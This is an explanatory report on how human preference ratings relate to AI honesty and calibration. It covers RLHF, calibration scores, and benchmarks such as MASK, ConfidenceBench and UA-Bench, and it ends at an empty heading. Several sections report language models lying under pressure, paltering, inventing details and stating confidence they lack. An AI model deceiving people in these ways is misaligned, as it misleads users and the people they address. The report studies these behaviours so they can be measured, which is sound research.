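# What human preference ratings of AI outputs measure, and how they relate to honesty and calibration

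## Preference ratings, honesty and calibration: the basic ideas

A preference rating is a person's answer to a stated question about which AI output is better, or how good one output is. Companies and researchers collect these ratings mostly for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the usual format, the pairwise comparison, a person reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks one, or declares a tie if the rules allow it. The comparison is blinded if nobody tells the person which system wrote which output.

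*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives this example of a question about an obscure fact: on which US television station did the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debut? Suppose a rater who has never heard of the series and cannot look it up must choose between two answers. One names the wrong station without a hedge (wording that lowers the confidence of a claim). The other names the right station and adds "but I am not sure". Some raters will take the unhedged answer as a sign of knowledge, while others will take the hedge as a sign of care. Either choice is recorded as one vote, indistinguishable from the vote of someone who knew the answer.

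### What the ratings are for

Public comparison sites rank models by votes. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two anonymous responses. Developers also compare versions of their own models before release. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes a screenshot of ChatGPT offering two completions from different beta models. The completions were very close in content, and Lambert uses them to illustrate how noisy this kind of data can be.

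Developers also use preference ratings to train language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model that can already follow instructions, collect ratings of model outputs, and use the ratings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people would choose. They commonly train it with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that converts choices between pairs of outputs into scores. The language model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model learns from texts and raters' choices, and these data don't show which answers were true unless the raters checked the facts.

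RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert lists it with instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. AI judgments have replaced some human ones, but Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

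For some tasks, preference is the only thing to measure. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and no answer key could settle which poem was better. There is an answer key for the television question, but the rater doesn't have it. Even then, the rater only has to prefer the chosen answer to the other one shown. Lambert notes that both answers may be wrong and that a model can still learn from the comparison.

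### Accuracy, honesty, calibration and self-awareness

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers or claims that are correct. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right has an accuracy of 70%, however sure it sounded.

A model is honest when what it asserts matches what it represents as true. Whether language models believe anything is disputable, so a test of honesty needs a working substitute for belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided its answers to related questions are consistent. One of the paper's examples concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. If a model gives this figure in reply to a neutral question but then writes in a press statement, for a client who wants good news, that the rate was below 5%, it is lying despite having an accurate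 belief. A model that answers 9% to every neutral question and also writes 9% in the press statement is making an honest error.

*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when a common model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to be making something up than reporting a false belief it has learned, so honest errors may be rarer than they look. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between errors that follow a model's inaccurate internal belief and errors that disregard its belief. The two kinds of error can be worded identically, so a reader cannot tell them apart. *Truthful AI* (2021) avoids the question of what a model believes by defining an AI "lie" as a falsehood that is actively selected for. On that definition, if raters keep rewarding a falsehood and training makes it more common, it is a lie whatever the model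 represents internally.

Statements can also be true but misleading. Liang and colleagues call this paltering and give the example of an AI assistant that writes "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns" but omits the high risks. The sentence agrees with the facts, and may agree with everything the model represents as true, so it would pass a sentence-by-sentence test of honesty. Ren and colleagues deliberately exclude such omissions from their benchmark, which measures only explicit falsehoods. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its model Claude sets a wider standard, under which honesty includes never creating false impressions, even through "technically true statements" or selective emphasis. This standard is closer to what a person choosing an investment needs, but it is harder to test because somebody has to decide which omitted facts mattered.

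Calibration is how closely the confidence attached to a set of answers matches the share of them that are right. Suppose a model labels each of 100 answers "90% sure" and 70 are right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it had labeled the same answers "70% sure", it would have been well calibrated but no more accurate. A model that labels its answers "half sure" when nearly all of them are right is also badly calibrated, because it is underconfident.

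Researchers have several formulas for scoring the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, but a useful score requires many answers. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, so a rater learns very little about the model's calibration from catching one of those errors or reading a single hedged answer.

A well-calibrated model's confidence can also be a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Yona and colleagues describe a model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones, an ability they call discrimination. They also simulated a less extreme case, a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding the least certain answers meant discarding 52% of its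 correct ones.

That brings in self-awareness, which here means only a model's ability to recognise and state what it knows, does not know and may have got wrong, and implies nothing about consciousness. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly divides honesty into self-knowledge, which is recognising what one knows, and self-expression, which is putting it faithfully into words. A model can have self-knowledge and still fail at self-expression. Suppose a model is asked the television question ten times and names one station six times and other stations four times. The model is evidently unsure, and an answer without a hedge hides that. Yona and colleagues would call a hedge faithful here, because the wording matches the model's internal uncertainty. A model that firmly names the same wrong station ten times is also faithful in their sense. They class such cases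 as "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix, so faithful wording does not guarantee that a model recognises everything it may have got wrong.

### Trust and deserved trust

Some studies ask raters which model they trust, or which seems more trustworthy, and psychologists have good reason to separate these questions. In a review of the field, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish actual (or deserved) trustworthiness, which is whether a system has the characteristics that make it worthy of trust, from perceived trustworthiness, which is whether people think it has them. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to rely on the system. Trusting behaviour is acting on that willingness, such as by following the system's advice or delegating a task to it.

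In the classic model, perceived trustworthiness leads to trust and trust leads to behaviour, but these links are unreliable. Everett and colleagues cite work in which people reported trusting an AI system but did not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural study in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgments by similar amounts after advice from either. A stated preference for the "more trustworthy" answer is therefore weak evidence about whose advice a person would take.

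The word "trust" also covers two kinds of merit. Everett and colleagues separate performance trust, which concerns whether a system is reliable and competent, from moral trust, which concerns whether it seems ethical and sincere. Accuracy falls mainly under performance trust and honesty mainly under moral trust. A rater who calls an answer trustworthy could mean either, and a highly capable system can still be deceptive. Some philosophers object that trust in AI is a conceptual mistake, because trust requires good will or commitments that a machine lacks. Everett and colleagues reply that people still treat AI systems as things they can trust, which is enough for a study of ratings.

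*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) takes the term "calibrated trust" from Lee and See's research on automation. It means that a user's confidence in a system matches what the system can and cannot do. People who trust a system too much are exposed to preventable harm, and those who trust a good system too little miss its benefits. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) makes explicit that this kind of calibration is a match between a person's trust and a system's trustworthiness. A model's own calibration is how well its stated confidence matches its results, so users can still trust a well-calibrated model too much or too little.

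*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports a stricter condition from the automation literature, that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts an accurate model because of its polished tone is right by luck, and would have trusted an inaccurate model with the same tone.

### What a rating responds to

Users can't observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues, according to an account by Schlicker and Langer that *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) adopts. Some cues are good evidence, such as a quotation that the reader can look up, but others have little to do with quality. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes research in which people considered more human-like systems more trustworthy, but their trust was no better calibrated. Lambert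 lists length, formatting, the opening words of an answer and agreement with the user as known sources of bias in preference data. Users may also think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast.

In the simplest account, a rating reflects quality as the rater perceives it, which depends on the answer itself, what the rater can check, and surface cues. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of raters can check the television question and choose the right answer. The other 80% cannot check it, and they choose the flat answer 70% of the time. The right answer gets 20% of the vote from those who checked and 24% from those who did not, so it loses 44% to 56%. Recruiting ten times as many raters would only make the 44% estimate more precise.

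More generally, if a share *c* of raters can check the answers and the others pick the unhedged wrong answer with probability *f*, the hedged right answer receives 1 − *f*(1 − *c*) of the votes. With *f* at 0.7, it wins a majority only if more than about 29% of raters can check. If raters preferred hedged answers, the right answer would win in this example, but that preference would also favour a hedged wrong answer over an unhedged right one.

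Human ratings should be a reasonable guide to clarity, tone and obvious blunders. Lambert observes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, which is why preference data work as well as they do. People also react to errors they can see. Everett and colleagues report that trust in an AI system falls quickly when it performs incorrectly, especially on tasks that people consider easy. Ratings are a much less convincing guide to accuracy on obscure facts, and honesty is harder still to judge. A rater who looks up the television station learns whether the answer was accurate, but to learn whether it was honest, the rater would need to know what the same model answers under neutral questioning. Measuring calibration requires a tally over many questions. A rater can't rely on hedges instead because, as Yona and colleagues warn, a model may learn to hedge whenever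 a rare name appears, regardless of its actual uncertainty.

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) describes a way to test whether a cue deserves people's trust, by changing the quality the cue is supposed to reflect and seeing whether people's judgments change with it. To test whether perceived honesty follows actual honesty, researchers would make a model more or less honest without changing how its answers sound, and then change how the answers sound without changing the model's honesty. If ratings measure honesty, they should change in the first case but not in the second.

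## Testing honesty and calibration directly

To find out whether ratings track a model's honesty or calibration, researchers must measure those properties without relying on raters. They do this by testing the model directly, mostly on questions with known answers.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has models add a whole number from 0 to 100 to each multiple-choice answer. The prompt defines 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among four options. This method works with any model, but the number is itself generated text, so it may reflect the wording of the prompt as well as the model's uncertainty.

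Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For multiple-choice questions, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide the probability of the chosen option by the total for all the options. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.42 and the other three letters 0.18 between them, its confidence in A is 0.42/0.60, or 70%. Free-text answers are harder because the same answer can be phrased in many ways, each of which may have a low probability. Xie and colleagues instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Companies often withhold token probabilities for their commercial models, so outsiders can't always use this method.

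Models can also express confidence in words. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) let models choose among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and assigned the phrases evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, with "medium" at 0.5 and "somewhat high" at 0.67. To test the calibration of hedges in an ordinary chatbot answer, someone must similarly decide whether "probably" means 60% or 80%. Readers form their own estimates of whether an answer is right, and may not agree with the number chosen.

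### Two ways to score calibration

The most common score is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, typically ten, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × |*acc*ₖ − *conf*ₖ|

Here *n* is the number of answers, *n*ₖ is the number in bin *k*, *acc*ₖ is the share of them that are correct, and *conf*ₖ is their average confidence. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.20. If it assigned 70% instead, its ECE would be zero.

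The Brier score does without bins. It takes the stated probability *p*ᵢ of each answer and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages the squared differences:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A lower score is better. If the model gives every answer 90% confidence, each right answer scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81. With 70% of the answers right, the average score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Lowering the confidence to 70% raises the score for a right answer to 0.09 but lowers the score for a wrong one to 0.49, and the average improves to 0.21.

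If answers are right with probability *q* and the model always states *p*, its expected squared-error score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). This is lowest only when *p* equals *q*, so a model can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

The remaining term, 0.21 in this example, arises because the model's confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose another model assigns 90% confidence to half its answers, of which 90% are right, and 50% confidence to the rest, of which half are right. Its accuracy is still 70% and its ECE is still zero, but its Brier score is 0.17. The Brier score therefore improves with better discrimination as well as better calibration.

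Researchers often measure discrimination separately with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, while the one that alternates between 90% and 50% reaches about 0.74.

Real models can do fairly well on discrimination and badly on calibration. Xie and colleagues tested five open models on seven tasks, using token probabilities to measure confidence. The models' average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81, but their average ECE ranged from 0.11 to 0.26. Confidence tended to be near zero or near one. Someone could use such a model's confidence to choose which answers to check first, but not to estimate the chance that a given answer is right.

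### Calibration is not a by-product of accuracy

For ConfidenceBench, which they released in July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that developers could not train on them. A quarter are spatial puzzles and a quarter are exact calculations. Another quarter ask for particular words in well-known books, and the rest ask for facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question. These are some of the results:

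| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated. However, Claude Opus 4.6 has the best Brier score only before rounding, and its lead over Gemini is much smaller than the variation between runs. The ECE figures are also noisy because each of the ten bins holds an average of only 20 answers per run, so the share of right answers in a bin can easily be ten percentage points off by chance.

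The differences lower down are much harder to attribute to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar accuracy, but Gemini's ECE was twice as high. Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get on average by guessing at random and saying "25%" every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was by far the worst of these, although it answered more than half the questions correctly.

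Some of the miscalibration was underconfidence. On the questions about unknowable facts, strong models tended to give a confidence of 25%, but their guesses were right far more often than that.

### How the question changes the confidence

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whose answer it appears to be. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open models multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer, which appeared in the conversation either as the model's own reply or as the user's. The models were more confident when the same answer appeared as their own, on average by 16 percentage points when confidence was measured with token probabilities, 18 when the models were asked for a percentage and 27 when they were asked for a phrase. The difference varied widely between models. With stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model and 35 for the larger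 Qwen3 model.

Presenting the answer as the user's also improved calibration, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend it as an easy remedy for overconfidence. Their study design may explain part of the improvement. They asked about all four options in turn, so three-quarters of the proposed answers were wrong. An overconfident model will usually score better on such a set if it becomes less confident about every answer, even if it gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

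Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers fixed and changed only how they measured confidence. They tested five open models on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. Besides the model's stated confidence in each answer, they measured the answer's token probabilities after different prompts. Average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had produced the answer and also asked for a probability. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt.

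In eight of the 20 combinations, the choice of prompt determined whether stated confidence or token confidence had the lower ECE. The prompt also affected how well token confidence ranked answers. Its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76 with the original prompt, while the AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.70.

Stated confidence also had problems. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, the models gave a correct answer only 5.6 points more confidence, on average, than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of pairs they gave both the same confidence. Replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the standard form made a bigger difference, raising confidence by 11.4 points. Most of these models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the prompt's effect on token confidence also appeared in models with up to 72 billion.

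A calibration score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. ConfidenceBench can compare models because it gives them all the same prompt, but its scores may not apply to ordinary chats, where users rarely ask for a confidence percentage.

### Testing honesty with MASK

A model can be well calibrated on neutral questions and still assert falsehoods when given a reason to. Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark tests for this with 1,500 examples. Each centres on a proposition that the researchers know to be true or false, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%."

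The test begins with a pressure prompt, a realistic scenario that gives the model a reason to assert something false. The model may have to write a press statement or a grant proposal, or continue a draft that already contains a falsehood. The researchers then ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two related questions, which a model with a settled belief should answer consistently. If the answers conflict, they record the model as having no belief, so its statement cannot count as a lie. They skip the belief questions for scenarios that supply the relevant facts in the prompt.

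Another language model then reduces each reply to a definite claim or to "no clear answer", and a program compares the claims. If the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie. Accuracy is measured separately, by comparing the belief with the truth.

In the results Ren and colleagues published in March 2025, none of the models they showed was plainly honest in more than 46% of the examples. The lie rates they list for ten models range from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but less honest, with rank correlations of 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty.

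Many later models lie far less often on this test. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, scores range from about 42% to 96%, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95%. But progress has not been steady. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It is more willing to follow instructions to say something it knows is false if doing so seems unlikely to cause much harm.

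The leaderboard score is the share of examples without a lie, so it includes evasive replies and cases where the model had no stable belief. Scale Labs puts these at roughly 25% to 35% of responses. A model that lied in 5% of examples, evaded or had no stable belief in 30% and told the truth in 65% would score 95%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) bases its discussion on a more conservative "normalized honesty" score, on which the code-writing model CWM gets about 45% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gets 88.3%.

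The automated labels are reasonably good but not precise. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated verdict in 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o, outside the pressured scenario, whether its earlier reply had been a lie, and its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time.

MASK also misses some lies, because it checks only one proposition per example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes an example in which the proposition was that a church's staff knew about its rodent problem. The model didn't lie about that, so MASK labelled the reply non-deceptive, even though the model had invented other details, including that the church was working with pest control. According to the paper, this is less serious when researchers use MASK to compare models, since large differences should still be visible.

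Who is deceived also matters when comparing MASK results with preference ratings. In some MASK scenarios the model lies to the user, but in others it helps the user mislead somebody else. MASK would count a false but reassuring press statement as a lie, but the user who asked for it may be quite satisfied when rating it, since other people are the ones deceived.

### Knowing what is missing

A self-aware model should be able to tell a question that nobody could answer from one that it cannot answer itself. The user should clarify the first kind of question and look elsewhere for an answer to the second. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind MASK) introduces UA-Bench, which tests whether models can make this distinction.

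UA-Bench has more than 3,500 questions. Some have definite answers but are very hard without outside help, such as olympiad mathematics problems and research questions that normally require a web search. Others have no definite answer, including school mathematics problems with a necessary figure missing. The model must give an answer, reply "Data Uncertain" if the question has no definite answer, or reply "Model Uncertain" if the question is answerable but the model can't solve it. No question has "Model Uncertain" as its fixed label, because that reply is right whenever the particular model fails to solve an answerable question.

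The score for how well a model recognises its own gaps is a version of the F1 measure common in machine learning. The formula is 2*R* / (1 + *R* + *W*), where *R* is the share of "Model Uncertain" replies among the answerable questions that the model failed to solve, and *W* is the share of "Model Uncertain" replies among the unanswerable questions, where that reply is wrong. A model that recognises half its own gaps and wrongly replies "Model Uncertain" to a tenth of the unanswerable questions scores 1.0/1.6, or 62.5%. The score for recognising faulty questions works the same way.

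On knowledge tasks, most of the 18 models were much better at spotting faulty questions than at admitting gaps in their own knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy on these tasks, 32.3%, and scored 72.0% on spotting faulty questions but only 29.0% on admitting its own gaps. GPT-4o answered only 10.4% of the answerable questions correctly but scored 66.6% on admitting its own gaps.

These scores should be read alongside the accuracy figures. A model that replied "Model Uncertain" to every answerable question and "Data Uncertain" to every unanswerable one would get a perfect self-awareness score without solving anything. Part of GPT-4o's lead may come from declining questions it could have answered.

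Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help models recognise gaps in their knowledge. On mathematics, the thinking version of the largest Qwen3 model was about as accurate as the ordinary version (80.0% against 78.9%), but its score for recognising such gaps was zero, against 84.8% for the ordinary version. Ren, Wang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on reasoning leads models to treat problems as solvable and to attribute failure to the question. However, a smaller Qwen3 model became better at admitting gaps in its knowledge when it used reasoning.

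Among newer models too, those that know more are not always better at admitting ignorance. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, but ranked 15th for declining to answer or admitting ignorance instead of answering wrongly. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones.

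Models probably have the most trouble recognising gaps in their knowledge when they keep giving the same wrong answer. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy. On subjects the training questions didn't cover, the models' confidence tracked how consistent their answers were rather than whether they were correct.

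### Why votes can miss calibration

Each of these tests pools results from many questions, while a pairwise vote concerns a single answer. Collecting more votes doesn't necessarily fix this mismatch, even if the raters are perfectly informed.

Suppose two systems give identical answers to 100 questions, and 70 of the answers are right. One system states every answer flatly, and the other adds "I'm 70% sure" to each. A rater who knows all the correct answers prefers the flat version when the answer is right and the hedged version when it is wrong. This seems sensible, since only a wrong answer needs a warning. The flat system then wins 70 of the 100 comparisons.

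If a flat statement counts as 100% confidence, the flat system scores 0 for each right answer and 1 for each wrong one, so its average Brier score is 0.30. The hedged system averages 0.21, which is better because lower scores are better. The rater chose the version with the lower Brier score on every question, yet the flat system still won by a wide margin despite its worse average.

This can happen because a vote records which version was better but not by how much. The flat version is better by only 0.09 on each of the 70 right answers and worse by 0.51 on each of the 30 wrong ones. Its advantages add up to 6.3 points and its disadvantages to 15.3, but the votes count all 100 differences equally.

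The result depends on the rater's preferences and the systems' accuracy. The hedged system would win if the rater also preferred its version for more than about 29% (two-sevenths) of the right answers. It would also win with the original rater if fewer than half the answers were right. For that rater, hedging gains votes on balance only when an answer is more likely wrong than right, so an accurate "70% sure" loses more votes than it gains against a flat statement.

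Treating a flat statement as 90% confidence instead of 100% would narrow the gap in Brier scores to 0.25 against 0.21 but not reverse it. The hedged system would be rated higher if the rater scored each answer by how much harm its confidence could do, with a flat error counting far more than an unnecessary hedge. It would also be rated higher if the rater saw all 100 answers together and judged which system's confidence matched its record, but that would be a calibration test.

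## How a blinded pairwise comparison is designed and scored

Before a rater picks one of two answers, the researchers choose the prompts, collect the outputs, decide what to hide and write the question the rater will answer. Any of these choices can change which model wins or what its win means.

### Choosing prompts and collecting outputs

Some studies let the raters supply the prompts. In the HUMAINE project, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK choose their own topics and talk to two anonymous models side by side. The topics are realistic, but few people will happen to ask a question that gives a model a reason to lie. Researchers who write the prompts themselves can include such questions, but the result then depends on which prompts they choose.

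The choice of prompts can greatly affect the result. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite coding problems to suit imagined users. Other language models then judged the answers from each user's point of view. For a beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons on the original problems and 77% on the rewritten ones. When the rewording was not tailored to the user, GPT-5.1 won 6%. Human judges' preferences might have shifted less, but a ranking based on one set of prompts may not apply to another.

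A model can also give a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next. In a Fraunhofer IIS study, *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues collected 20 answers from each of four models and kept one good and one bad answer per model. In one of their tests, Luminous Base produced both the highest-rated text and the lowest-rated one. GPT-4's two texts were in the middle, but it had the best average. A study with one answer per model could easily have ranked Luminous Base first or last.

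In longer conversations, the two exchanges can diverge. HUMAINE prevents this by sending every user message to both models, although a follow-up prompted by one reply may fit the other poorly. Sometimes a model returns no answer. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses models as judges, excludes such cases and acknowledges that this may bias the selection. A model that fails mainly on hard prompts would benefit, because its failures would not count against it.

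### Why raters should not know the source

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested how much a source label affects people's judgment. They showed 505 people in the US comments on news articles, half of which contained a logical fallacy. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but the researchers told one group that a human had written them and another that an AI had. Two more groups saw labels for mixed authorship, and a fifth saw no label. Each participant rated the logic of 32 comments and then, at the end, rated the commenter. These are the average ratings for three of the groups, on scales from 1 to 5:

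| Label | Trust in the commenter | Overall evaluation of the commenter | Logic of the fallacious comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 | 3.91 | 3.35 |
| AI | 2.93 | 3.15 | 2.53 |
| None | 2.83 | 3.11 | 2.40 |

The "AI" label made little difference compared with no label, so the "human" label probably raised trust, unless the people who saw no label assumed that an AI had written the comments. Comments without fallacies received similar logic ratings whatever the label, so the "human" label misled readers when the reasoning was bad. Nahar and colleagues did not compare two AI models, but a well-known company's name could plausibly have a similar effect.

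Participants who trusted the commenter more also gave a higher overall evaluation, with a correlation of 0.89. A halo effect, in which one overall impression drives every rating, could explain this, although Nahar and colleagues do not use the term. Another explanation is that trust is a large part of what people value in a commenter. In either case, the two scales were almost interchangeable. Their internal consistency was 0.84 for trust and 0.89 for the overall evaluation, so even if they measured exactly the same thing, they would correlate at only about 0.86, provided their errors were independent.

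Blinding prevents a model's name from creating a halo effect, but other features of an answer still can. A fluent opening paragraph, for example, can raise a rater's opinion of the answer's honesty, accuracy and usefulness together. If a model wins on all three, raters may have judged each quality separately or based all three ratings on one overall impression.

Blinding also leaves the style and length of the answers unchanged. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes removing model-specific formatting and stylistic markers "where possible". Regular users may still recognise a model by phrases it often uses. Removing style completely would mean rewriting the answers, which could also remove the hedges that a study of honesty needs to keep. Some public comparison sites instead adjust for style when they calculate scores. In HUMAINE,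 participants also watched the replies appear, so they could see which model was faster.

### Sides, wording and ties

Raters may favour whichever answer they see first or on the left. *DARC* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, which is to randomise which answer appears on which side, separately for every rater and every comparison. The order of the comparisons is also random, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same comparisons.

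Human raters may not need much correction for answer position on average. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time in a dataset of 27,734 comparisons with randomised positions. Three language models judging the same pairs all favoured the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time.

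Randomising the order of the answers stops raters' preference for one position from favouring either model, but that preference still adds noise. If 65% of attentive raters prefer model A, but a fifth of all raters always choose the left-hand answer, model A's share falls to 62%. Random order can also come out uneven in a small sample. In *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, the correct option was second in most of the items human raters saw, so their preference for the second option could reflect position, correctness or both. Showing each model on each side equally often avoids this problem.

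The wording of the question determines how much raters must decide for themselves. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) asked reviewers which of two texts followed the instructions better and which was better written. A language model answered the same questions and agreed with the reviewers on the direction of preference in 63% of pairs for instruction-following but only 40% for writing quality. There were only 30 pairs, with one reviewer each, but higher agreement on instruction-following is expected because instructions give both judges something definite to check.

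"Honesty" is a particularly difficult word to use in a question. Popp and colleagues told their participants that it covered correctness, adherence to the source text, relevance and completeness, which is mostly accuracy by the definitions used here. Even with this definition, nine of the 20 participants said in interviews that they found it hard to judge whether a text was honest. Some rightly pointed out that they would need to know the author's intent.

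Researchers must also decide whether to allow ties. Without ties, raters who see no difference have to pick an answer anyway, perhaps because of its length or tone. But a tie can mean that both answers are good, that both are bad or that the rater can't tell. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that, in public votes, the difficulty and subjectivity of the question predicted ties better than the closeness of the two models' ratings. A tie on an easy question may show only that both models could answer it.

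### Raters and what they may check

Who should rate the outputs depends on whose preferences the study is meant to measure. Petrova and colleagues recruited people by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, then weighted the results to match census data. By contrast, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, used three ordinary users and described the exercise as a sanity check that lacked the statistical power for firm conclusions.

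Paid raters may rush, so many studies include attention checks. In *DARC*, some pairs contain one plainly irrelevant or nonsensical response, which an attentive rater should reject. These checks identify raters who aren't reading, but not those who read carefully without knowing enough about the subject to spot a mistake.

Training can make raters more consistent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) required participants to reach at least 80% agreement with expert ratings on five practice questions before starting. They then saw an expert-validated reference answer beside each response they rated. Such ratings measure whether answers meet the experts' standards more than what untrained users would prefer.

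The information raters are given matters even more. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) gave raters the question, the reference answer and two anonymous responses. They asked raters to judge correctness first and to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. Raters could also choose "both bad / cannot judge". Across 1,500 pairs, the raters' verdicts matched those of an automatic scorer 94.9% of the time. Providing the reference answer suited the study's aim of checking whether the scorer marked answers correctly, but it means the result does not show that people can recognise correct answers unaided.

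Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, instead asked two raters which of two short claims "appears more trustworthy", without giving them a reference answer. The researchers had asked language models to write misleading stories, but the resulting claims were mostly not false. In an audit of 150 claims that had passed the study's credibility filter, 114 were true, 28 were unverifiable, eight were misleading and none was verifiably false. The two raters still agreed on 87% of 200 pairs. They evidently shared a sense of what looks trustworthy, although the claims probably contained little outright falsehood to detect.

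The protocol with the answer key measures accuracy, and the one without it measures perceived trustworthiness. With the key, every rater should choose the right answer to the television question, even if that answer is hedged and the wrong one isn't. Neither protocol measures honesty, which requires a test like MASK.

### Measuring agreement

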